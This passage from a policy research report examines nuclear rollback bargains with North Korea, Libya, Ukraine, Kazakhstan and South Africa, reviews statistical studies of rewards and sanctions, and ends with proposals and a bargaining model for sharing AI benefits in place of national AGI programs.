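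KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and canceled the project that May. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test a little over four months later.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The IAEA was confident that North Korea had stopped operating and building its plutonium plants. The small reactor could have made at most about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms over the eight years. The unfinished reactors together could have made about 275 kilograms a year, according to a CIA estimate that Sokolski (2002) reprinted in *Beyond the Agreed Framework*.

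How much the freeze prevented therefore depends on whether North Korea could have finished both reactors. A 1999 congressional report estimated that finishing them would take six years. The table assumes that work continued from 1994 and that both reactors ran throughout 2001 and 2002.

| Without the freeze | Extra plutonium by the end of 2002 | Bombs at 5 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea never finishes the larger reactors | 48 kg | About 10 |
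| It finishes both and runs them at 70 percent of capacity | 433 kg | About 87 |
| It finishes both and runs them at full capacity | 598 kg | About 120 |

The CIA reportedly estimated that the freeze had prevented the production of about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium, which is within the range for what the reactors could have produced if finished. That may be too high, because North Korea might not have finished them. Inspectors found important parts missing from the 50-megawatt reactor in 1994, the 200-megawatt reactor still lacked complete outer walls in 2002, and the country's economy was in steep decline. It is fairly safe to say that the freeze prevented the production of several dozen kilograms of plutonium, and it could have prevented several hundred.

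The freeze also greatly reduced North Korea's ability to make bombs, and the effect lasted, whether or not its desire for them changed. North Korea did no maintenance on the 50-megawatt reactor, and by 2007 a visiting Stanford group thought that neither of the larger reactors could be saved. When North Korea resumed making plutonium, it had only the small reactor.

Sokolski was less impressed, because he thought enrichment could give North Korea as many as 30 bombs before 2009 even if the freeze continued. He was right that freezing one route to a bomb left another open. But his forecast assumed a new enrichment program would develop quickly, and North Korea didn't show foreign scientists an enrichment plant until 2010.

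### The case that North Korea always wanted the bomb

Both lists of program starts used in the statistical studies date North Korea's weapons program to the early 1980s, long before the deal. Robert Gates, then CIA director, told Congress before the deal that the "sole purpose" of North Korea's reactors was to make plutonium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*. Gates exaggerated slightly, since the small reactor was supplying about 2 megawatts to the local town when the Stanford group visited in 2004, but that is far too little to justify a reactor program.

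North Korea's behavior during the freeze also suggests it wanted to be able to resume the frozen work. It told inspectors it needed to run some reprocessing equipment for a short time each month so that the equipment would work if the deal collapsed. It wouldn't let them monitor tanks of liquid waste that held evidence about its past plutonium production. In 2002 the CIA judged that North Korea had continued its weapons program throughout the freeze.

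This explanation is hard to reconcile with North Korea's offer to give up its best route to a large arsenal. In 1993 it had done only modest research on centrifuges. A government set on having many bombs would have had little reason to let two large plutonium reactors fall into ruin in return for reactors it couldn't run without foreign help.

But North Korea was under threat of American attack, so it may have thought it would lose the plutonium plants anyway. It also kept the small reactor in working order throughout the freeze and restarted it within weeks of the agreement's collapse. It seems the government was willing to give up a large arsenal but wanted to keep the option of a small one.

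### The reactors as proof of American commitment

*Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) argues that North Korea mainly wanted a secure and lasting relationship with the United States. The Soviet Union had collapsed, North Korea's economy was failing, and its leaders had made normal relations with Washington a priority. The plutonium program was their only bargaining chip. If they gave it up for a written promise, the United States would have no reason to keep that promise afterward. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides may prefer a deal but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

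According to Lawrence, the light-water reactors were a way around this problem. About 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, so the suppliers would have to spend billions before the reactors produced any electricity. They would then want the reactors to run safely for decades so they could recover their money. North Korea would depend on the suppliers for fuel and expertise. With each stage of construction, both sides would have more to lose by withdrawing.

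This theory explains why North Korea insisted on nuclear reactors even though coal or oil plants would have been cheaper, faster to build and easier to connect to its weak electricity grid. It also explains why North Korea risked the whole deal by arguing over who would supply the reactors. A government interested only in electricity shouldn't have cared, but one that wanted to bind the United States to a commitment would have wanted American reactors and American money. After Washington called for an end to KEDO, North Korea's foreign ministry described the reactors as "a physical guarantee" of confidence between the two countries.

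Lawrence also interviewed American officials. Robert Gallucci, who led the negotiations, said the project would have left the United States "hardwired in". But two officials who joined the talks later, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, saw the reactors as merely an odd North Korean demand and blamed the collapse on North Korean cheating. Lawrence had no access to North Korea's internal records, and North Korean diplomats had good reason to tell Americans that everything depended on American behavior.

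Some of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that North Korea wanted the reactors themselves. It began discussing light-water reactors with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and the Soviets promised it some in 1984 but never delivered them. North Korea therefore wanted this technology before it sought a commitment from Washington. Prestige, electricity and reassurance could all have contributed to its demand for reactors in 1993.

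If Lawrence is right, civilian reactors could have reduced North Korea's demand for weapons by making it feel safer, but electricity alone would not have done so. This is a narrower version of the satisfaction claim, and it makes the supplier's identity crucial. A reactor from a country that posed no threat to North Korea would have provided the same electricity but much less reassurance. Washington left its allies to pay for the reactors, which also weakened the signal that North Korea was supposedly looking for.

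In the Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, uses Sagan's three models and also concludes that deep fears about security dominated North Korea's decision to build and keep the bomb. He finds that domestic politics and diplomacy reinforced those fears. The same fears could have led North Korea both to seek a settlement and to prepare for its failure.

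### Whether anyone properly tried the exchange

38 North's *KEDO* (2021), by a former KEDO official, denies that the project failed and says the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". It notes that Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, could see the construction site from a passing train. A nearly finished reactor would have given the United States something real to bargain with, and Kim would have had to choose between electricity and nuclear weapons before North Korea had tested one.

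There is good evidence that the offer was never fully delivered. Construction was years behind schedule even before the enrichment dispute, the oil came irregularly, and neither government opened an office in the other's capital. KEDO still had to arrange insurance for the suppliers against accidents, North Korea needed an expensive new grid, and the United States had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement before KEDO could deliver the main nuclear parts. Any of these unmet requirements could have stopped the project even if both governments had acted in good faith.

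KEDO's official reason for canceling the reactors was that North Korea had repeatedly failed to carry out its side of the supply contract. Quinones (2006), in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, blames growing mistrust between North Korea on one side and the United States and Japan on the other. The record better supports Quinones, because each side had real complaints about the other well before 2002.

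### Why the dates don't settle the question

If North Korea began enrichment work before the other side had broken any important promise, it looks as though it always planned to cheat. If it began after years of delay, the work looks more like insurance. But the estimated dates differ by several years:

- A Japanese double agent cited by Sokolski said that Pakistani engineers began helping North Korea in 1994 and that centrifuges arrived in 1996.
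- Lawrence says the program was dormant until 1997.
- The CIA estimated in 2002 that the centrifuge program had begun about two years earlier.

If the earliest date is right, the work started around the time the deal was signed. By 1997 oil shipments had been irregular for about two years, and KEDO was only starting to prepare the construction site. By 2000 the reactors were far behind schedule. The double agent's account is the most damaging to North Korea, but it comes from a single source and conflicts with American intelligence.

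Even knowing exactly when North Korea began enriching uranium wouldn't reveal its motive. A government determined to get a bomb could have waited until 1997 for money or the right contacts, while one that sincerely wanted better relations could have started in 1994 because it didn't trust Congress to pay. Secret enrichment broke North Korea's promises in either case, but it is consistent with both a fixed desire for weapons and a hedge.

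The agreement included a better test, but the deal collapsed before construction got far enough to trigger it. Once much of the first reactor was built, North Korea would have had to accept full inspections and account for its past plutonium production before receiving the nuclear parts. Refusing at that point would have been strong evidence that it valued its weapons program more than the reactors or better relations. If it had agreed, it would have given up secrets it had protected since 1992, and Lawrence's theory would have looked much stronger, although North Korea might still have wanted the bomb it was giving up.

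The promise of reactors, only partly delivered, wasn't enough to make North Korea give up the option of a bomb. The case leaves open what effect finished reactors and normal relations would have had.

### North Korea's position since its first test

North Korea kept bargaining after 2006. It shut down the small reactor in July 2007 under a new agreement and blew up the cooling tower the next year. After visiting Yongbyon in February 2008, Hecker concluded that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other governments kept their promises, but had retained the ability to restart it. That agreement broke down too, and North Korea tested a second device in 2009.

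North Korea's public position has since hardened. In 2012 it amended its constitution to call itself a nuclear weapons state. A North Korean official said in 2013 that "denuclearization" meant completely removing the American nuclear threat, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*. A 2022 law declared the country's nuclear status irreversible. In September 2025 its leader, Kim Jong Un, said he would never give up nuclear weapons but could talk to the United States if it stopped demanding that he do so. Many analysts think North Korea now wants other countries to accept it as a nuclear power. The United States can't offer this recognition in return for disarmament, because North Korea would have to keep its weapons to benefit.

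## Economic inducements in Libya, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and South Africa

Libya, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and South Africa each gave up nuclear weapons or a weapons program completely between 1990 and 2004, which researchers call rollback. North Korea, by contrast, kept the option of a bomb through decades of bargaining. Libya, Ukraine and Kazakhstan got money, trade, fuel or security promises in return. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret and nobody paid it to do so, so its case shows how far a government's desire for nuclear weapons can fall without inducements.

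Ukraine and Kazakhstan had never decided to seek a bomb. They inherited Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Their decisions to give up those weapons are therefore weaker evidence of a change in demand than the decisions by Libya and South Africa to end programs their governments had chosen and paid for.

| | Libya | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
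| What it held | Centrifuges, parts and a warhead design | About 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical Soviet warheads | About 1,400 strategic Soviet warheads and 600 kg of highly enriched uranium | Six bombs of its own |
| Main benefits | End of American sanctions | Reactor fuel, debt relief, aid and security assurances | Aid, payment for uranium, investment and security assurances | None for the bombs |
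| Main pressure | Sanctions and fear of attack | Isolation and loss of foreign loans | American and Russian diplomacy | Sanctions over apartheid |
| Change at home | Officials who favored foreign investment gained influence | Independence and economic collapse | Independence and a search for investors | New president and the end of apartheid |
| What participants said decided it | Disputed: the economy, the Iraq war or patient diplomacy | Compensation, assurances and fear of isolation | Recognition and investment | Peace in Angola and the end of the Cold War |

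### Libya's search for a bomb

Muammar Qaddafi seized power in 1969 and began trying to get nuclear weapons the next year. He wanted to gain prestige in the Arab world and match Israel's weapons, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how other countries pressed Libya to disarm. During the 1970s Libya asked China, Pakistan and India to sell it a finished weapon, and all three refused. Libya also gave Pakistan's program between $100 million and $500 million for "full access", but seems to have received only some training.

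Libya also got civilian nuclear help. The Soviet Union sold it a 10-megawatt research reactor in 1975 on the condition that it ratify the NPT. The reactor started up at Tajoura in 1983, and the next year Libyan scientists used it for plutonium experiments that violated safeguards. Libya had also asked Moscow for a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant. A senior Soviet official later said both sides obviously understood that the purpose was military, and the deal fell through. In 1986 Moscow canceled a planned power reactor, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev worried about proliferation.

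A research reactor and technical advice from the IAEA did not visibly reduce Qaddafi's interest in a bomb. Libya never got a power reactor, but with so much oil it had little need for nuclear electricity.

The main problem for Libya's nuclear program was a shortage of experts. IAEA advisers found expensive equipment sitting idle because the country had too few people to run it. A uranium conversion plant that Libya bought from Japan arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libya didn't put it together until 1998.

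Qaddafi's reasons for wanting a bomb changed in April 1986, when American aircraft bombed Libya after a terrorist attack on a Berlin nightclub. The strikes hit one of his homes, and he now wanted protection against American attack, which no reactor supplier could give him. He said in 1990 that the United States would no longer think of attacking if Libya had missiles that could reach New York.

Libya bought its first centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network in 1991, then refused to pay because they were outdated. In 1997 it ordered 20 more and most of the parts for another 200. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and it also received a Chinese warhead design. By the end of 2002 it had only one working group of nine centrifuges and had never run them with uranium.

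### Sanctions and the decision of 2003

The United States stopped buying Libyan oil in 1982 and imposed comprehensive sanctions in 1986. The UN added its own in 1992, after investigators blamed Libyan agents for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya's oil industry depended on American equipment that it could no longer buy. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* quotes the head of the national oil company as saying in 1999 that his staff had been going to junkyards for parts. In 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s.

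In the mid-1990s, Libyan officials who wanted foreign investment quarreled openly with hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. Qaddafi sided with the reformers in 1998, announcing that "the fashion now is the free market and investments." Jentleson and Whytock note that this fits Solingen's theory about leaders who depend on the world economy. But Qaddafi made his largest payment to Khan in 2001. He seems to have been exploring a settlement while building a bomb in case the settlement failed.

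Libya had tried to trade away its program before the UN sanctions of 1992, but American officials showed little interest because they wanted Qaddafi gone. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya settled the Lockerbie case, and American sanctions would end if it gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects in April 1999. The next month, according to the American negotiator Martin Indyk, it offered to end the weapons programs too. The Americans dealt with Lockerbie first, partly because their intelligence agencies saw no urgent threat.

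Serious talks about the weapons began in March 2003. That October, American and British intelligence officers intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of publicizing it. Inspectors were in the country within two weeks. On December 19 Libya announced it would give up its weapons programs.

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision. Cheney pointed out that Libya announced it days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with it. Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said his government had carefully studied the country's future.

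The timing supports Armitage. Libya had admitted its nuclear ambitions and surrendered the warhead design before the capture, and the capture then made Qaddafi hesitate. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, reassured him in a half-hour phone call.

The wider threat of attack is harder to dismiss. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) stresses that the Bush administration issued no explicit threats and set no deadline. But Libya's foreign minister recalled that Algeria's president passed on a message in 2001 that Bush would destroy the weapons himself if Libya kept them. Libya expanded its program after that warning, so threats alone had not been enough. It gave in when it also had reason to believe that admitting to the program wouldn't bring an attack.

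Researchers also disagree about the sanctions. Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, concludes that sanctions failed in Libya and that positive inducements worked, while Jentleson and Whytock think sanctions were a key part of the pressure. This is partly a dispute about labels, because the main inducement was an end to sanctions, which Libya valued only because the sanctions hurt.

It is less clear whether Qaddafi's desire for a bomb had weakened by 2003. Peck, drawing on a history by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes Libyan reviews from the 1990s that judged nuclear weapons a "passive deterrent" with no positive results. A government convinced of this would hardly have paid Khan at least $100 million soon afterward. Some Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer, in interviews described in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, that the program had never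 amounted to much and that Libya had got a lot for giving it up. Qaddafi's son Seif and the head of the program believed it had been five years from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that was unrealistic, but if Qaddafi believed it too, he gave up a program he still valued because he valued ending Libya's isolation more.

### Ukraine's warheads and reactor fuel

Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* recounts that Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory in 1991. Ukraine couldn't fire the missiles because Moscow kept the launch codes, and it couldn't have replaced the warheads as they aged because it had no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium.

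Ukraine's demand for nuclear weapons seems to have been weak at first. In July 1990, before independence, its parliament declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire them. The 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had made many Ukrainians hostile to anything nuclear. In 1991 and 1992, some 2,500 tactical warheads went to Russia before anyone had agreed on a price for them.

Ukraine's interest in keeping its remaining nuclear weapons grew as relations with Russia worsened over separatism in Crimea, the division of the Black Sea Fleet and Ukraine's energy debts. In November 1993 parliament approved a plan to eliminate only 42 percent of the strategic warheads. Some members wanted protection from Russia, and others wanted more compensation for giving up the weapons.

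Ukraine was in a poor position to hold out. Prices rose more than a hundredfold in 1993, and according to Euromaidan Press (2014), Ukraine couldn't get reconstruction loans from the International Monetary Fund and World Bank until it settled the nuclear issue.

The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal in Moscow on January 14, 1994. Its annex, in the National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994), set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, enough to run five large reactors for a year.

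The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle missiles and silos, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. The United States also gave Russia $60 million to start turning warhead material into fuel, according to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*. In February Russia agreed to write off some of Ukraine's debt. Middle East Transparent describes this as payment for the uranium in warheads that had already left Ukraine, apparently the tactical ones. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996.

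Russia could dilute the highly enriched uranium in the warheads and sell it as reactor fuel, and Ukraine wanted its share of the value. The fuel Ukraine received was therefore payment for property, although it resembles a civilian benefit given in place of a weapon. The payment made disarmament easier to defend in parliament and helped keep Ukraine's reactors running, but it didn't address the fear of Russia that had made some politicians want to keep the warheads.

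In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. American officials insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because the word "guarantee" might have implied that the United States would send troops. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* says the assurances restated existing commitments and "lacked real teeth."

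Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* defends the deal by arguing that Ukraine got its main demands, and that keeping the weapons would have made it an outcast like North Korea, with no international support in a crisis with Russia. The American diplomats who negotiated the deal had reason to present it as a success, but Ukraine did have few good alternatives. The deal paid Ukraine to carry out a policy it had announced in 1990 and then begun to doubt.

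### Kazakhstan's wish for investment and recognition

Kazakhstan inherited 104 of the largest Soviet missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, along with bombers and their cruise missiles. Russian forces controlled the weapons. Kazakhstan also had the Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet Union had set off 456 nuclear explosions. A movement against the tests won wide support, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's leader, closed the site in August 1991, four months before the Soviet Union ended.

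In early 1992 Nazarbayev suggested that Kazakhstan might keep some of its nuclear weapons for a time, because it lay between Russia and China and had a large Russian minority. That May, in Washington, he agreed to give them up and signed a preliminary agreement with the oil company Chevron. The final contract, for the huge Tengiz oil field, followed in 1993, with a projected investment of $20 billion over 40 years.

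Kazakhstan completed its entry into the NPT on February 14, 1994, while Nazarbayev was again visiting Washington. President Bill Clinton announced the same day that American aid would rise from $91 million to more than $311 million a year. A month earlier, Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had said arrangements were in place for "fair and timely compensation" to Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Ukraine, according to govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). Kazakhstan received the same Budapest assurances as Ukraine, and China gave it a separate assurance in 1995. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995.

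The United States also bought uranium directly. Kazakhstan had found about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, in a poorly protected warehouse. The warehouse was at the metallurgical plant that now hosts the IAEA's fuel bank. Kazakhstan told the United States, and in November 1994 American transport planes flew the material to Tennessee. Kazakhstan reportedly received about $25 million in cash and goods.

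If Kazakhstan had wanted nuclear weapons, $25 million would have been a very low price for enough uranium to make two dozen bombs. The government had reported the uranium on its own initiative because it wanted help removing a danger. Nazarbayev later presented the whole policy as a way to win recognition and foreign investment for a new country, and the Chevron contract was worth far more than any payment for nuclear material. The benefits probably ended his hesitation of early 1992, but most of Kazakhstan's reluctance to own nuclear weapons came from the history of the test site.

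### South Africa disarms without a buyer

If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, South African planners intended to reveal their six bombs privately to Western governments and, if that failed, to test one openly. They hoped this would frighten the West into helping them, and had no battlefield use in mind for the bombs.

That threat faded in December 1988, when South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a peace agreement under which about 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola and neighboring Namibia would become independent of South Africa. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the weapons program. In February 1990 he also legalized the African National Congress and freed Nelson Mandela, which began the end of apartheid, the system of white minority rule. South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991, and de Klerk told the world about the bombs in March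 1993, after workers had dismantled them.

De Klerk told parliament that the peace agreement and the end of the Cold War had made the bombs unnecessary, and that keeping them had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. He later said he had never seen the point of using such a weapon in a bush war. So a new leader who had always been skeptical of the bombs took over just as the main threat disappeared. Some critics suspect that white officials also wanted to keep the bombs from a Black-majority government, which would mean they valued the weapons only as long as they controlled them.

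De Klerk's government hoped to benefit from ending South Africa's isolation. But other countries couldn't have paid it to give up its bombs, because it hadn't admitted to having them. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the legal conditions for lifting them concerned political prisoners, banned parties and racial laws, not nuclear weapons. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, under IAEA inspection, and has since turned down American offers to take it. Its desire for a bomb fell because its security and politics changed.

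### Statistical studies of rewards and sanctions

Rupal Mehta, a political scientist, counts 36 countries that have started nuclear weapons activity, 27 of which have stopped. In 14 of the 27, a new leader had taken office less than a year before the talks that ended the program began, Mehta writes in Good Authority's *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now?* If countries changed leaders every four years on average, we would expect about seven such cases. The pattern suggests that inducements work best when domestic politics is already changing, as in South Africa.

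Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, uses data on nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007. It finds that countries offered political and military rewards were more likely to stop this activity, while sanctions and military force may have made stopping less likely. Mehta's book *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) tests political, military and economic rewards alongside economic and military punishments. It concludes, as quoted in a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that rewards work best when combined with the threat or use of sanctions. This conclusion is more favorable to sanctions than the dissertation's, and it fits Libya well.

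Petrovics looked for smaller changes by recording whether each country with a weapons program expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants in the year after it faced a given policy.

| Policy | Chance of a reduction, with and without the policy | Chance of an expansion, with and without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% and 5.1% | 15.5% and 14.1% |
| Limited defense agreement | 13.7% and 6.3% | 14.1% and 14.9% |
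| Foreign aid | 5.9% and 9.2% | 12.7% and 15.7% |
| Sanctions over the nuclear program | 6.3% and 9.1% | 16.4% and 14.4% |
| Military dispute | 8.6% and 6.5% | 16.2% and 10.5% |

Petrovics then used logistic regression to separate the effects of the policies from one another and from changes over time. Nuclear cooperation agreements were associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a reduction (a coefficient of 0.59), a statistically significant result. Sanctions, foreign aid and defense agreements had no clear effect in either direction.

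But military disputes had an even larger coefficient for reductions, 1.03, which multiplies the odds of a reduction by about 2.8. They also nearly doubled the odds of an expansion. The results therefore support Petrovics's preference for cooperation over coercion only in that cooperation carries less risk of making a program grow.

Counting plants is also a poor way to measure rollback. Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up thousands of warheads between them, but Petrovics's list of cases shows no reductions for either because they had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to close. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China account for 58 of the list's 103 years with reductions. Many of those reductions were probably closures of old or surplus plants rather than responses to a foreign offer.

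Fuhrmann, whose data on agreements Petrovics used, found that the same kind of agreement made countries more likely to start a weapons program. Both findings could be true, because Fuhrmann studied countries without programs and Petrovics studied countries that already had them. An agreement might give countries without a program new skills, while giving countries that already have one benefits they could lose.

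*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) shows why rewards are likely to go to governments with little interest in a bomb. In the model, an armed government accepts an offer only if it is worth at least as much as keeping its weapons, and the other side offers no more than the harm it expects from them. If the other side puts that harm at 0.5 and the government values its weapons at 0.3, any offer between those figures suits both, but no deal is possible if the government values them at 0.7.

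Mehta's own theory similarly predicts that governments with a weaker desire for weapons are more likely to accept rewards, while the keenest ones face threats. Suppose ten governments that are about to stop pursuing weapons anyway receive rewards, and ten determined ones face sanctions. If all of the first group and two of the second stop, rewards appear to succeed 100 percent of the time and sanctions 20 percent, even if neither made any difference.

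Benson and Wen also find that a government can't profit from building weapons just to sell them if the other side knows exactly what it will do. If the government were certain of payment, it would save the cost of building them and hope to be paid anyway, but then the other side would have no reason to pay. Inherited weapons avoid this problem because they cost their owner nothing to build. Paying Ukraine and Kazakhstan was also unlikely to encourage imitators, since no other government could expect to inherit an arsenal from a collapsing superpower.

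### Whether broken promises weakened later offers

*One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad 2004) called Libya a model for ending a weapons program without overthrowing the government. But many Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer in 2005 and 2006 that they felt cheated because the deal hadn't revived the economy and other countries still treated them as inferior. In November 2009, Libya held up a flight that was due to remove its last highly enriched uranium, and Seif Qaddafi complained to American officials about how little his country had received. The uranium left a month later.

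Libya also wanted a security guarantee in 2003 and didn't get one. Qaddafi's son Seif said one of his father's hardest worries was that Western governments might later support an uprising against him. Britain promised in a 2006 letter not to use force against Libya's political independence. In 2011 Britain, the United States and their allies bombed Qaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

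The negotiators of the 2003 deal had wanted it to persuade other governments to disarm. But according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, memoirs and interviews suggest that no senior adviser raised the effect of bombing Libya on other countries' nuclear decisions. Barack Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried about the lesson for Iran. Leaders who doubt that an American promise will bind the next president can cite this omission as evidence.

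Iran and North Korea both publicly cited Libya as a warning against giving up a nuclear program. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* quotes Ali Khamenei telling Iranians that their country would not follow Libya's path. In 2016 North Korean state media said that Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein had met destruction after giving up their nuclear programs. These statements are weak evidence that events in Libya changed either government's decisions, because both were defending policies they already had. North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs before the Libyan uprising began.

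Their behavior in negotiations is more informative. In May 2018 North Korea threatened to cancel a summit with Trump after his national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for its disarmament. Kim Jong Un still met Trump the next month. Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death. It had begun insisting on keeping some enrichment well before Qaddafi's overthrow.

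Russia broke its promises to Ukraine by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) also faults the other signatories for not doing enough to stop Russia. In a December 2024 statement reported by the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" and rejected any substitute for full NATO membership. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, then explained that it was seeking the alliance. Ukraine would demand much more today than it accepted in 1994.

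Russia's attacks on Ukraine don't seem to have made Kazakhstan want its warheads back, even though Kazakhstan received the same assurances from Russia and shares a much longer border with it than Ukraine does. Kazakhstan ratified a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2019, five years after Russia took Crimea, and chaired a meeting of the treaty's members in 2025.

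## Proposals to offer AI benefits in place of national AGI programs

Some researchers have proposed a bargain over AI that resembles the nuclear offers to North Korea and Iran. One project, or a few, would develop the most capable AI, and other states would receive part of the gains in return for not competing. Supporters hope that with fewer competitors, developers would be under less pressure to neglect safety.

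The proposals differ in how much restraint they would require of a state. Some would have it leave the most advanced work to others, and some would let it keep its own program if it accepted safety rules.

### What the proposals offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three linked commitments for the United States and its democratic allies. These countries would regulate frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. They would also share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and keep advanced chips and high-risk models from states that refused to join. In an interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe called the plan an adaptation of the Atoms for Peace deal.

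Recipients could choose among subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power to run them, support for local expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A member could still have its own frontier developers if they met the safety standards, so the proposal mainly offers benefits in return for accepting regulation.

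Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to chips as the main incentive. States could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that they met its safeguards. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project with companies to train the largest models. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cut off for breaking the rules would soon fall behind. But a state needs the same chips for its own AGI program, so the offer is more like supplying enrichment equipment under inspection than supplying electricity. It relies on monitoring and the threat of a cut-off rather than on reducing states' desire for a national program.

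Other proposals would reserve the most advanced work for an international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. One would let only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" train models using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Countries with frontier developers would therefore have to give up existing programs, which is much harder than promising not to start one. The incentives in these proposals include a part in the joint research, a share of AI technology, and trade with other members. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty that applies the same safety rules to everyone, including any international laboratory.

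The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, comes closest to making the satisfaction claim about AI. CNAS (2025) advises the US government to support useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning a country's own supply of computing power for frontier models. It also recommends continuing to help Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates develop secure data centers, so it apparently doesn't expect applications alone to satisfy those two governments.

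### A model of a leader that shares with a rival

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine when such a pact could last with nobody to enforce it. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and the leader starts ahead by a certain number of discoveries. Both are trying to reach a breakthrough they call transformative AI, and neither knows how far away it is. Each period goes as follows:

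1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident or other failure, which costs both states λ.
3. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, which ends the race.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

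A discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each state if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. Both states value a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff today.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant, but it never shares the breakthrough. If either state breaks the pact, they race from then on.

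In one of the paper's examples, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. The expected loss from failures, λ × φ, is 0.25 for each state doing research. Under the pact, the laggard saves 1.25 per period in research costs and failures and still receives discoveries, but it gives up its chance of winning, which is worth 5 more per period than losing. The leader is certain to win and avoids the laggard's failures, but each discovery it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss worth 8.55 today (0.45 × 19).

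| Leader's lead in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would break the pact | Would keep it | Race |
| 2 | Would keep it | Would keep it | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Would keep it | Would break it | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race. With a very large lead, the leader in this example gains 8.55 by withholding a discovery and loses only about 6.4 from the race that follows. About 2.7 of that loss comes from the laggard's failures. The other 3.7 arises because the laggard learns slightly faster from its own research than it would under the pact.

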